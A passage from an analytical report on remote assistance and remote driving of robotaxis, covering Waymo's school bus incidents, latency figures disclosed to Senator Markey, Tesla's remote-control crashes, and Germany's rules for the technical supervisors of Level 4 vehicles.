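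The Oltorf Street case therefore has two possible explanations. The car may have been unable to read the signals, or it may have read them fairly well but given the assistant's answer more weight than its own evidence. The second problem would be much easier to fix. The NTSB's final report could show which explanation is correct if it includes what the ADS had detected before the answer arrived.

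The evidence for the general pattern is still limited to two cases at one company, and the assistant's role in one of them is known only from press accounts. The evidence is also biased toward failures, because a car that correctly rejects a wrong answer breaks no law and causes no crash, so nobody outside the company hears about it. If Waymo's tests for each software release showed that its cars reject most wrong answers about signs and signals, the distinction between obstacles and rules would mostly disappear. NHTSA's inquiry could also provide evidence by establishing how many of the later school bus incidents followed advice from an assistant.

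### Asking two people, ruling out questions, or staying put

One remedy is to require a second opinion before a car acts on a risky answer. In the invented example, a second assistant's "No" would reduce the chance of active signals from 1.5% to about one in 6,500 if the two assistants' errors were independent. The errors wouldn't be entirely independent, since both assistants would look at the same camera pictures, perhaps with the same glare or obstructed view. The second assistant would at least have to answer without seeing the first one's reply.

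Second opinions also take staff, and demand for staff can jump. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and some sent requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up and the delays added to the congestion, the company explained in The Verge's *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco*. Doubling every request would make such a backlog worse. A fleet would need far fewer staff if it asked a second person only when an answer would release a car that has stopped for a school bus, a red light or a police officer. The opposite mistake, answering "Yes" about a bus whose signals are off, would only keep the car waiting.

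Waymo could also bar its cars from asking remote assistants certain questions. A car that has stopped for what may be a loading school bus could wait until the lights go out or the bus leaves, regardless of remote advice. It would occasionally wait a long time behind a broken-down bus, which a person on the spot could resolve. The school district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road entirely at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Koopman also urged Waymo to stand down around school buses in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Unlike a ban on remote answers, a stand-down would also have prevented the autumn violations, in which the cars drove on because of their own error. It is the better emergency measure while the cause of the incidents is unknown, but it takes the cars away from many trips that involve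 no bus.

Stopping whenever there is doubt is the safest rule beside a school bus, but elsewhere a stopped car can itself be a hazard, as the jams during the power cut showed. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that SAE International should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. At the scene of a shooting, a police officer had to move a Waymo car into a parking garage by hand, taking about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The default should therefore depend on what the car has stopped for. German law imposes a general duty on Level 4 vehicles to refuse manoeuvres that would endanger people, but a vehicle can meet that duty only when it recognises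 the danger.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the safety of the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged in combination. Waymo's assurances address what the car does with bad advice but not how often assistants give it. A regulator could ask for the share of answers that are wrong, by type of question, and the share of those wrong answers that the cars act on. Companies could measure the second share in simulation by giving their cars wrong answers, including a "No" about a school bus with its lights flashing.

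## Remote driving: control from a distance and its limits

A remote driver's mistake usually affects the vehicle's motion directly, whereas a remote assistant's mistake does so only if the automated driving system (ADS) acts on it. SAE International's J3016 defines remote driving as the real-time performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback, by a remote driver. This includes braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. The remote driver also detects and responds to hazards, or completes that work if the software does only part of it, and can override the ADS on steering and speed.

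Remote driving is not a form of driving automation. A car with no self-driving software can have a remote driver, and some companies run services with such cars. SAE International avoids the popular term "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats the wording of SAE's J3016 and labels it the "current consensus".

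### The control loop

Remote driving is a loop that repeats for as long as the car moves. Cameras on the car film the road, an on-board computer compresses the video, and a mobile network carries it to the remote driver's desk. The driver watches the screens, decides what to do, and turns a wheel or presses a pedal. The network carries the command back to the car, where the computer applies it to the steering, motor or brakes. The cameras film the result, and the driver corrects the steering or speed as needed.

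Every stage takes time, so the remote driver always sees where the car was a moment ago. Suppose the car drifts left and the driver steers right. For a fraction of a second the screen still shows the car drifting left, so the driver may steer further. When the picture catches up, the car is heading too far right. Drivers can cope by going slower, or by making small corrections and waiting to see the effect of each.

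The remote driver also can't feel the car. In one of SAE International's examples, a tyre bursts on a Level 3 car, and the person in the driver's seat notices the poor handling and pulls over. The standard accepts a driverless Level 3 car only if its remote user can notice such failures, respond to alerts, and take over almost in real time. Because a remote user wouldn't feel the tyre burst, the car would have to report the fault, or the user would have to work it out from the video.

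### Why a joystick can change the automation level

In her interview with Brooke and Visnic, Barbara Wendling gives the example of a car that must cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. The key question is who does the time-critical work, which is to judge whether the gap in the oncoming traffic is long enough and keep judging it until the car is back on its own side.

If a person sends instructions, they give the car permission to break its usual rule about yellow lines, but the ADS still waits for a gap and can abandon the pass if another vehicle appears. The car is therefore Level 4. If a person instead steers the car past the obstacle with a joystick, that person is watching the oncoming traffic, and the ADS has not performed the whole driving task in a situation that can arise on any city street. A design that relies on a person to take over in such a case is Level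 3.

Using a joystick does not always lower a car's automation level. Under J3016, a person may temporarily operate a vehicle built for driverless use, for instance to deal with a fault or a brief departure from its operating limits. The Level 4 delivery vehicle had already parked itself safely before a remote driver returned it to its yard.

A harder case is a car that stops safely behind the double-parked vehicle without help and only then gets a remote driver. Under Wendling's answer, the car is Level 3. The text of the standard offers some support for Level 4, since the car would have remained safe without a remote driver. How often the fleet needs remote driving probably matters too. A company that uses it only after rare breakdowns has a better claim to Level 4 than one that uses it to get around every delivery van.

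### How old the picture is

Senator Markey asked the companies how long a car's request waits before a person begins to deal with it, and how long the car takes to carry out the person's action. Most of the companies that gave figures reported only the time a signal spends in transit. Waymo said its figure leaves out the time needed to assign, review and answer a request.

The table combines figures from the companies' letters and their later correspondence with Markey's office. The last column converts each figure into the distance a car covers at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second).

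| Company | Latency disclosed in 2026 | Distance at 30 mph in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms one way (median) | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms one way (median) | 3.4 m |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms one way; worst case 500 ms | 1.3 to 1.9 m; worst case 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms one way | 2.7 m |
| Motional, car to person | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional, person to car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
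| Zoox | 333 ms (worst case only) | 4.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | None | – |

By Motional's two figures, when a car is travelling at 30 mph, the picture that reaches the desk shows the road as it was when the car was 4 metres further back. A command takes another 80 milliseconds to reach the car, which travels about one more metre in that time. The car therefore travels about 5 metres before a command can take effect, even if the person reacts instantly. If the person needs a full second to notice a hazard and respond, the car travels another 13 metres before the brakes start to slow it. Motional's staff do not drive its cars, so the example shows only what its link would mean for a company that wanted to drive remotely at city speeds.

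Motional's two directions probably differ because the video contains far more data than a command and takes time to compress and display.

Waymo claims that the network matters more than distance, noting that its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that latency for Waymo's staff abroad is two-thirds higher. Both are partly right. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 miles adds about 8 milliseconds, a small part of the 150-millisecond total. The Philippines are about 11,000 kilometres from California, which adds at least 55 milliseconds each way. More than half of the extra 100 milliseconds is therefore a physical minimum that no better network could remove.

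The effect of the extra time depends on the job. An exchange with a Waymo assistant lasts seconds, most of which the person presumably spends looking and deciding. Another 200 milliseconds of round-trip delay makes the advice only slightly older, and the car has to check it against the current scene anyway. A remote driver would face the same extra delay in every steering correction. Waymo says that remote driving is far more sensitive to latency than remote assistance.

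Markey's office treats the wide range of average latencies as a sign of serious risk, although it concedes that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote *assistance* becomes dangerous. Tesla gave no latency, which is more worrying because it is the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff take direct control of a car's driving.

### Evidence from a simulator and from Las Vegas

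The office cites a simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation* (2019), for its claim that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Twenty-eight people drove through several scenarios with different delays. A delay of about 300 milliseconds already made their driving worse, and the participants lost confidence in remote driving as the study went on. Variable delays did not consistently make things worse.

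This evidence does not establish that driving with a delay is dangerous, because people who drive less well in a simulator do not necessarily crash more on the road. The participants were also not trained remote drivers, who may learn to allow for a delay.

But in another respect the office understates the problem, because it compares the 300 milliseconds with one-way delays. A delay in a simulator affects the whole loop, from the driver's movement of the wheel to the result on the screen, so it should be compared with a round trip. If commands travel as fast as video, Waymo's round trip takes 300 milliseconds from its US centres and 500 from the Philippines, Nuro's takes 400 and Motional's takes 380. Only May Mobility's usual 200 to 280 milliseconds is below the level at which the volunteers' driving got worse. These links may be adequate for advice, but most of them would be poor for driving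 at normal speeds.

Evidence from real streets comes from Vay, a Berlin company whose remote drivers deliver rental cars to customers, who then drive the cars themselves. Hans (2025) studied remote driving in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car, and classified 183 cases where the safety driver stepped in because of the remote driver's performance.

Such a study can find mistakes that crash reports miss, since the safety driver corrects many of them before they cause a crash. It covers only human performance, so it doesn't measure how often the network or the vehicle fails. The count of 183 also can't be turned into a rate without the distance driven. Vay's operational safety department supported the work, which gave Hans access to data that outsiders rarely see, but Vay has an interest in the result.

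Each of the 183 interventions in the study depended on a safety driver who could see the road directly and reach the brake. A company that removes the safety driver has to prevent the mistakes that led to those interventions by other means, such as training, lower speeds or automatic braking.

### Low-speed control at Tesla and Waymo

Tesla relies mainly on low speed to limit the risks of remote driving. It told the senator that its staff take direct control only in rare cases, after every other option has failed. Before that, they can advise the car, change its destination or a waypoint, reboot its systems, or "nudge" it a short distance forwards or backwards. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. The aim is to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for the police or a Tesla employee.

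Tesla's description is not entirely consistent, because the company also writes in its letter that direct input begins only when the car is stationary. Either way, the car has stopped or nearly stopped before the person takes over.

The speed limit reduces the risk a good deal. With Motional's 380-millisecond round trip, a car at 10 mph would travel 1.7 metres before a command could take effect, compared with about 5 metres at 30 mph. It would also hit with one-ninth of the energy. A car at 10 mph can still badly hurt a pedestrian, particularly a child whom the cameras don't show well.

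Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a similar tool. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a member of Waymo's US-based event response team could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

A car stopped in a freeway lane is in immediate danger from traffic behind it, so moving it slowly on to the shoulder may well be safer than waiting for help. Tesla's broader power also covers cars that are merely stuck, and the case for moving those remotely is partly convenience. The argument for letting a remote person drive a car weakens the longer the car can wait safely.

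### Crashes with a remote person in control

Tesla has had several crashes with a remote person driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described three, based on the company's reports to the federal regulator:

- In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board requested help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
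- In January 2026, again in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver took over and hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, a robotaxi in Houston had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While a remote person was moving it out, it went on to a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Nobody was hurt in Houston, and the car had minor damage. Neither Austin car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla's 10 mph limit presumably reduced the damage in all three cases. But safety monitors on board did not prevent the Austin crashes, which suggests that a person in the car is a less reliable safeguard when someone else is controlling it. Vay's safety drivers in Las Vegas, by contrast, were there to correct a remote driver.

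Tesla does not publish how many times its staff take control remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often remote driving goes wrong. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports only cover collisions.

By November the count had risen to five, according to the regulator's data cited in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). Three of the crashes happened after Tesla began removing safety monitors on 22 January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the remote operator took over. Tesla left the remote operator out of the driver field in two of the reports, so only the written accounts show that someone was driving remotely.

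Motorhead, a blog strongly critical of Tesla, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. By that rough count, remote driving accounts for about one in nine. If staff really take control only rarely and for short distances, the risk per mile must be much higher than when the software drives. This is partly because remote drivers get only the hard cases, such as a dead end or a construction site. Latency may also contribute, but at 8 or 9 mph the car travels only a metre or two during the delay, and a poor view of kerbs and slopes could explain these crashes just as well.

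Motorhead also found no account of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This supports the two companies' statements that their staff do not drive. The lack of such accounts is much weaker evidence about remote advice, because Waymo's report on the San Francisco moped incident left out the remote assistant's reported part in it.

### Germany's remote driving ordinance

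Tesla uses remote driving to rescue robotaxis, whereas Germany has made rules for using it for whole journeys. The *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (StVFernLV) took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. It allows companies to drive vehicles on public roads from a control station, with nobody in the driver's seat, within operating areas the authorities have approved.

The person at the station is legally the driver, and the vehicle does not need to be able to drive itself. This distinguishes the ordinance from Germany's rules for Level 4 vehicles, under which a technical supervisor can approve manoeuvres but does not steer.

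The ordinance makes services like Vay's rental car delivery possible. The company tested its cars in Hamburg before the rules existed and built its commercial business in Las Vegas. Its service doesn't need self-driving cars, because the customer does most of the driving. But a remote driver can drive only one car at a time, so the saving comes between deliveries, when the driver can switch to a car in another part of the city.

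The ordinance also makes latency a more serious issue than it is for robotaxis. A Level 4 car that loses its connection can still bring itself to a stop, because its own sensors detect the road. A remotely driven car without an ADS may be able to brake automatically but can't identify a good place to pull over. The operator has to plan for lost connections, for example by choosing routes with good mobile coverage and streets where a sudden stop is less dangerous.

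### Where advice becomes driving

Some remote staff can start a car, stop it or tell it which way to go. Their work falls between steering a car from a desk, which is clearly driving, and telling it that an object is an empty bag, which is clearly advice. How a regulator classifies these staff affects, for example, whether they need California's special permit.

In an example from J3016, a person parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the car's path, the person releases the button and the car stops. SAE International calls this person a remote driver, even though they never touch the steering or the pedals, because they are the one watching for obstacles.

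The Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, set out a test for remote driving in 2023 that also covers watching the road. BSI adopted it in its vocabulary for automated vehicles in April of that year. Under this definition, remote driving means doing any of five things from beyond line of sight: steering, accelerating, braking, releasing a brake, or watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". BSI's previous definition, from March 2022, was close to J3016's and covered only performing the dynamic driving task in real time.

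The new test is more concrete, since an official can check whether a person has a brake button more easily than whether that person performs "part of the dynamic driving task". It also treats someone whose job is to watch for danger and act at once as a driver, even if they never intervene. BSI's definition of remote assistance excludes such immediate interventions. The following table applies both approaches to cases from the companies' accounts and from J3016, though several of the answers are a matter of interpretation.

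| What the person does | Under J3016 | Under BSI's 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the key-fob button beside a car that is parking itself | Remote driving | Not remote driving, because the car is in sight |
| Steers a stuck Tesla at up to 10 mph | Remote driving | Remote driving |
| Prompts a stopped Waymo car to roll on to the shoulder at 2 mph | Depends on whether the ADS still watches for hazards | Probably remote driving, because the prompt sets the car moving |
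| Watches a Level 4 car continuously in order to stop it in an emergency | No defined role; the ADS needs no such help | Remote driving |
| Suggests a path that the car checks and then drives | Remote assistance | Remote assistance |
| Tells a stopped car that a school bus's signals are off | Remote assistance | Remote assistance, on a literal reading |

Waymo told the senator how fast the car moves under the tool and who may prompt it, but not whether the ADS keeps looking for people and vehicles and can stop the car by itself. A regulator would need to know this. If the ADS does both, the prompt is close to the advice that Waymo's assistants normally give. If the remote person is the only one watching, they are in the same position as the person with the key fob, but further away and looking at a delayed picture.

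The school bus on East Oltorf Street is a harder case. The ADS released the brake, not the remote assistant, but the car was stopped and moved after the assistant answered. Koopman makes a related objection to Waymo's statement that its vehicle is always "in charge" of the driving task. A vehicle can be in charge of the task without performing all of it, so the statement does not rule out the assistant doing some of the driving.

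There are good reasons not to call such answers driving. The assistant does not have to react quickly, and the car still watches for collisions while it carries out the manoeuvre. J3016's police officer with a loudspeaker is not a remote driver either, even though cars move because of what the officer says. If giving any information that set a car moving counted as driving, many people on a busy street would be drivers.

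The comparison with the officer is less convincing when the car sends a specific question to a specific person and acts on whatever answer comes back. An answer the car always accepts is effectively a command, even if the company calls it advice. The distinction between advice and command therefore depends partly on how often the car rejects answers, which a regulator can't learn from the assistant's screen.

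Latency is another practical check on whether someone is driving or advising. If a half-second delay would make the person's contribution unsafe, that contribution has to happen in real time, which is the core of J3016's definition. Such a delay is safe for a path suggestion that the car rechecks and for an answer about a bus, although the answer can be wrong for other reasons. It is unsafe for an order to stop for a pedestrian who has just stepped out. Motional's staff can direct a car to stop while they assess an emergency scene. They would be advisers if the car had already dealt with the immediate danger, and closer to drivers if the car relied on them to notice it.

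DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, distinguishes people who act on the driving system from those who support its operation. It also says that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the developer must include that intervention, and the driving scenarios in which it may occur, in the safety demonstration. This rule covers advice as well as steering, so a company could not avoid it by changing its staff's job titles. Waymo maintains that its cars are safe without any answer from a remote assistant, but it would first have to demonstrate this.

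## Germany's technical supervisor for Level 4 vehicles

German law defines the powers, duties and qualifications of the person who supervises a driverless vehicle, whereas companies in the United States largely decide what their remote staff do and what to call them. In July 2021 Germany added §§ 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG), which let Level 4 vehicles run without a driver in approved areas. Section 1d defines the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) as the natural person who can deactivate such a vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it.

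To deactivate a vehicle, the supervisor switches off the autonomous driving function, and the vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition rather than losing power in the middle of the road. A release is permission for a manoeuvre that the vehicle may not carry out on its own. The supervisor does not steer, unlike a remote driver under the remote driving ordinance.

### Why the law requires a person

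The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds Germany, was written on the assumption that every moving vehicle has a driver, but a Level 4 vehicle has none. The federal government explained how it dealt with this in the bill and explanatory memorandum it sent to parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021).

The government relied on a resolution that the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, a United Nations working party, adopted in September 2018. In the government's reading, driverless vehicles are compatible with the Convention if a person, who may be outside the vehicle at any distance, can deactivate them. The supervisor's power to deactivate a Level 4 vehicle serves the same purpose as the driver of an ordinary car making sure that it stops when it has to.

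This reading was open to challenge, because a resolution is a recommendation and does not amend a treaty. The parties to the Convention have since added Article 34 bis, which took effect in July 2022 and treats the driver requirement as met if an automated driving system complies with national technical and operating rules. Germany could therefore presumably change the supervisor's role now without breaching the treaty.

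The technical supervisor has the power to release manoeuvres because the government expected driverless vehicles to need permission for exceptions to traffic rules. Drivers often get past an obstacle by cooperating with each other and bending a rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van. The government expected driverless vehicles to obey the rules to the letter and, at least at first, to get stuck in such places.

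The government also insisted that the supervisor be a natural person, not a company or department, because it did not want a firm's internal organisation to interfere with the supervisor's duties.

### What the vehicle must manage by itself

Under the technical conditions in Section 1e, the vehicle must handle the whole driving task within its approved operating area, without a driver intervening or a supervisor watching it permanently. The vehicle's *keeper* (*Halter*), the person or company that runs it on its own account, chooses the operating area and applies to the authorities for approval. For a robotaxi, the keeper would normally be the fleet operator. If the vehicle can't follow the traffic rules at some spot, such as a level crossing without barriers, that spot cannot be part of the area.

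Most of the vehicle's obligations in § 1e have a counterpart among the supervisor's duties in § 1f.

| Situation | What the vehicle must do | What the supervisor must do |
|---|---|---|
| The trip can continue only by breaking a traffic rule | Go to a minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres and send data about the scene | Assess the proposal and release it if it does not endanger road safety |
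| Another obstacle prevents the vehicle from managing alone | Ask for a manoeuvre in good time, then carry it out by itself | Assess the situation and release or set a manoeuvre |
| One of its functions is impaired | Report this without delay | Evaluate the report and take any steps needed for road safety |
| The vehicle needs deactivating | Signal this in good time, and go to a minimal risk condition once deactivated | Deactivate it without delay |
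| It reaches a system limit or the edge of its area, or develops a fault | Go to a minimal risk condition | Contact the passengers at once and make the scene safe |
| The radio link breaks or an intruder gains access | Go to a minimal risk condition | The same, if another link still works |

The last row includes a difficult case, because a supervisor can't talk to passengers when the link has failed. The government addresses this by reading the requirement for an adequate radio link to mean that if one connection fails, a second one, for example to the supervisor, still works.

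The Act does not define "in good time" in seconds. The lack of a fixed limit matters less because a Level 4 vehicle can stop safely without an answer from the technical supervisor.

### From a blocked lane to a release

The government's memorandum describes a two-lane street with a solid centre line and a stationary obstacle in one lane. A driverless shuttle carrying passengers might arrive behind the obstacle.

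1. The shuttle works out that it can continue only by crossing the line. It stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It alerts the supervisor, proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor contacts the passengers, tells them what has happened and makes sure that the shuttle is not creating a hazard.
4. The supervisor assesses the proposed manoeuvre and releases it.
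5. The shuttle drives around the obstacle by itself.
6. The keeper stores the data on the intervention, including the commands sent to the shuttle, its position and the latency of the connection.

In Barbara Wendling's example of the double yellow line, the supervisor's release determines only whether the shuttle may cross, so the supervisor's role is close to remote assistance. According to the German federal government, the supervisor never handles short disturbances that need a quick solution, because the vehicle must deal with them alone.

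Parliament tightened the fourth step. Under the government's draft, the supervisor had to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. Read literally, that came close to a duty to agree. The Bundestag's transport committee added that the supervisor must evaluate the manoeuvre and may release it only if carrying it out does not endanger road safety, as set out in its report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). The committee also gave passengers the right to deactivate the vehicle.

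The memorandum also gives the examples of a traffic light stuck on red and a crashed car that blocks the lane and can only be passed on the opposite side. A release can let a vehicle that has stopped on the hard shoulder drive on slowly to the next lay-by, where passengers can get out more safely. This takes the vehicle from one minimal risk condition to a better one.

### When the vehicle must refuse

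If the system allows it, the supervisor may also set a manoeuvre instead of choosing one the vehicle proposes. The vehicle must check this manoeuvre, and if it would endanger other road users or bystanders, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition instead of carrying it out.

The American companies make similar promises in their letters to Senator Markey, but Germany approves a vehicle only if it will refuse manoeuvres that would endanger people. This duty is narrower than Zoox's promise to reject anything that conflicts with reality, because it doesn't require the vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre merely because the supervisor has misread a sign. Property falls under a separate requirement that the vehicle have a system designed to avoid and reduce damage.

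German law also gives the remote person a different kind of decision to make. On East Oltorf Street, the Waymo assistant had to tell the car whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals, and answered incorrectly. Under § 1e, the car would propose passing the bus, and the supervisor would have to judge whether that was safe. A supervisor who misread the lights could still approve the manoeuvre, so the German procedure would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, but it would make the supervisor responsible for the manoeuvre and not just for an answer about the lights.

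The procedure fits less well when a vehicle can't determine whether a rule applies. The Act covers a trip that can continue only by breaking the law, but a car that rates a bus's signals as probably off is not clearly in that position. The Act doesn't specify how much confidence is required before the vehicle may drive on without a release. The obligation to follow traffic rules applies either way, so a manufacturer has good reason to choose a cautious threshold.

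### Before a stopped vehicle drives on

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022) sets detailed rules for the supervisor. It took effect in July 2022 and was last amended by an Act of 12 May 2026.

Under § 14 of the ordinance, the supervisor may end a minimal risk condition only after investigating what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and must document the result. A shuttle behind a broken-down van is in a minimal risk condition, so the rule seems to apply to an ordinary release as well as to a breakdown.

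How much work this involves depends on what counts as an investigation, for which the ordinance sets no standard. If looking at the camera images and logging a reason is enough, it might add a few seconds. If the authorities expect a technical check every time, passengers could wait much longer and the supervisor could help far fewer vehicles.

If the stopped vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, it must leave the road without delay, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data. If the investigation always had to come first, a vehicle could block a tram line while the supervisor completed it.

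If a defect triggered the stop, the supervisor must take over and drive the vehicle manually until the defect has been permanently repaired. The ordinance also allows helpers with the right licence to do this. Someone probably has to travel to the vehicle, because the 2021 law does not provide for the supervisor to steer it remotely. A fleet operator therefore needs people near its vehicles even if its control centre is in another city.

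### What the supervisor does not have to watch

The supervisor must be ready to act at any time, but does not have to monitor the vehicles continuously. The German federal government calls the task an *Evidenzkontrolle*, a check of what is evident. The vehicle must alert the supervisor with a sound, a message on a screen or another noticeable signal, and the supervisor must respond.

The technical supervisor's duty to deactivate the vehicle applies when the vehicle indicates that deactivation is necessary. As with Waymo's approach, this leaves a gap, because a vehicle that misreads the road without detecting the error gives no such indication.

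A supervisor who happens to see on a screen that a shuttle is driving the wrong way down a one-way street can deactivate it, because the vehicle must accept deactivation at any time. But § 1f does not expressly require them to do so unless the vehicle has signalled. A court might well find such a duty in the general law of negligence. The Act would be clearer if it said that a supervisor who notices a danger must act on it.

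Because technical supervisors do not monitor vehicles constantly, one person can also look after several. According to the government's memorandum, a supervisor may be responsible for more than one vehicle as long as they can perform their duties in each case. The memorandum gives no maximum number, and neither do § 1d, § 1f or sections 13 and 14 of the ordinance.

The authority could presumably still cap the number of vehicles for a particular fleet through its permit. The fleet operator has to prove to the authority that the supervisor can deactivate vehicles and release manoeuvres at all times throughout the operating area. The authority can add conditions to a permit whenever they are needed to ensure the requirements are met, and it must revoke the permit if deactivation or release is no longer guaranteed.

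### Who may do the job

The ordinance distinguishes the supervisor from helpers, whom the supervisor may use with the keeper's consent.

| Requirement | Technical supervisor | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering | At least three years' work in transport or the motor trade |
| Manufacturer's training | Completed course on the vehicle | Course at least once a year, ending in a practical test with simulated faults |
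| Driving licence | Valid for the vehicle's class | The same, for anyone who releases manoeuvres or drives manually |

The supervisor must also be reliable. The authority reviews a certificate of good conduct and extracts from the official driver records, and candidates with more than three penalty points are ineligible.

A helper can release manoeuvres, so the person who decides whether a shuttle may cross a solid line could be a former bus driver. An engineer still has to serve as supervisor and document that the helpers have passed their training. § 14 requires annual training only for helpers, so a supervisor who took the manufacturer's course years ago appears to satisfy its wording, even if the software has changed many times since.

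Under § 13, the keeper must either qualify as supervisor itself or appoint someone who does, and must provide suitable rooms and computer systems. It must have each vehicle checked every day before service, beginning with a test drive, and fully inspected every 90 days. If it adds or replaces staff, it must tell the authority without delay. These rules suit a bus company with a depot better than a robotaxi service whose cars run around the clock, but they leave little doubt about who is on duty and who maintains the vehicles.

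### Who is liable after a crash

The keeper bears most of the risk. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, a keeper is liable for injury and damage that the operation of a vehicle causes, even if nobody made a mistake. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The rule long predates driverless vehicles, and the 2021 law kept it.

Section 8 exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from the keeper's strict liability. A slow driverless shuttle has no driver to sue either, so its victims could have ended up without a claim under the Act. The government closed this loophole by ending the exemption for vehicles in autonomous operation.

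In an ordinary car, the driver is liable as well. Section 18 presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This presumption does not apply to the technical supervisor, who is not a driver. A victim who sues the supervisor must show that the supervisor intentionally or negligently breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm.

For most victims this makes little difference, because the keeper has to pay anyway. It can matter after a very serious crash, because strict liability for a vehicle in autonomous operation is capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one event, twice the ordinary limit. If the harm came to €14 million, the victims would have to prove somebody's fault to recover the remaining €4 million. Proving the supervisor's fault would usually make the keeper liable too, since the German government says that a keeper who delegates the task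 generally answers for that person's fault.

The keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor. This protects the supervisor from a ruinous claim and means the victim can be compensated even if the supervisor can't pay. It does not protect the supervisor from prosecution, for example for causing injury by negligence.

To prove fault, a victim needs to know what the technical supervisor did. The Bundestag committee expected most keepers to hire a service firm with several employees instead of appointing one person, which would make it hard for an outsider to find out how the supervisor had reacted. It therefore gave people with a claim arising from a crash a right to the keeper's stored data, including whether anyone had approved a manoeuvre. Claimants need only make it credible that the vehicle was involved and that they need the data.

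An injured person's right to data is a valuable part of the German scheme. In a case like the San Francisco moped incident, a German keeper would have to store the commands it sent and disclose the relevant ones to an injured rider with a claim. The data would not show why the supervisor released a manoeuvre unless the keeper also recorded what the supervisor saw.

### Objections in parliament and the replies

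The transport committee heard experts on 3 May 2021 and debated the bill on 19 May. The Free Democrats (FDP), then in opposition, voted for it but complained that it left the supervisor's qualifications and the staffing ratio to a later ordinance. They asked for proportionate requirements, which they said would make the technology easier to introduce and give bus drivers future jobs in which their experience still counted.

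The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, rejected the FDP's resolution, but the ordinance partly meets it by allowing experienced helpers. The remaining objection is that every vehicle still needs an engineer as supervisor. An engineering background helps with interpreting a fault report or investigating why a vehicle stopped, but less obviously with deciding whether to pass a van, which an experienced driver may judge better. A fleet operator can divide the work between engineers and experienced drivers, but it must still find engineers willing to hold the legal responsibility.

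The FDP and the Greens also criticised the rules on responsibility. The FDP wanted the liability of the supervisor and their helpers settled. The Greens wanted responsibility divided more precisely between manufacturer, keeper and supervisor, and argued that only the manufacturer can recognise many of the technology's dangers. CDU/CSU replied that liability would ultimately always be a matter of insurance.

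That works well for most victims, who need someone able to pay, but less well for the supervisor, who wants to know in advance what counts as a mistake. The committee's amendment helped by making assessment and road safety part of the duty to release. But the supervisor still has to guess how thorough an investigation must be and what to do about a danger that the vehicle has not reported.

How companies will share the costs also remains unsettled. In May 2026 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research services, judged that keeper liability protects victims without gaps. They considered it harder to clarify how responsibility is divided between insurers and manufacturers and to align German law with the EU's new rules on AI.

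### Little regular service to learn from

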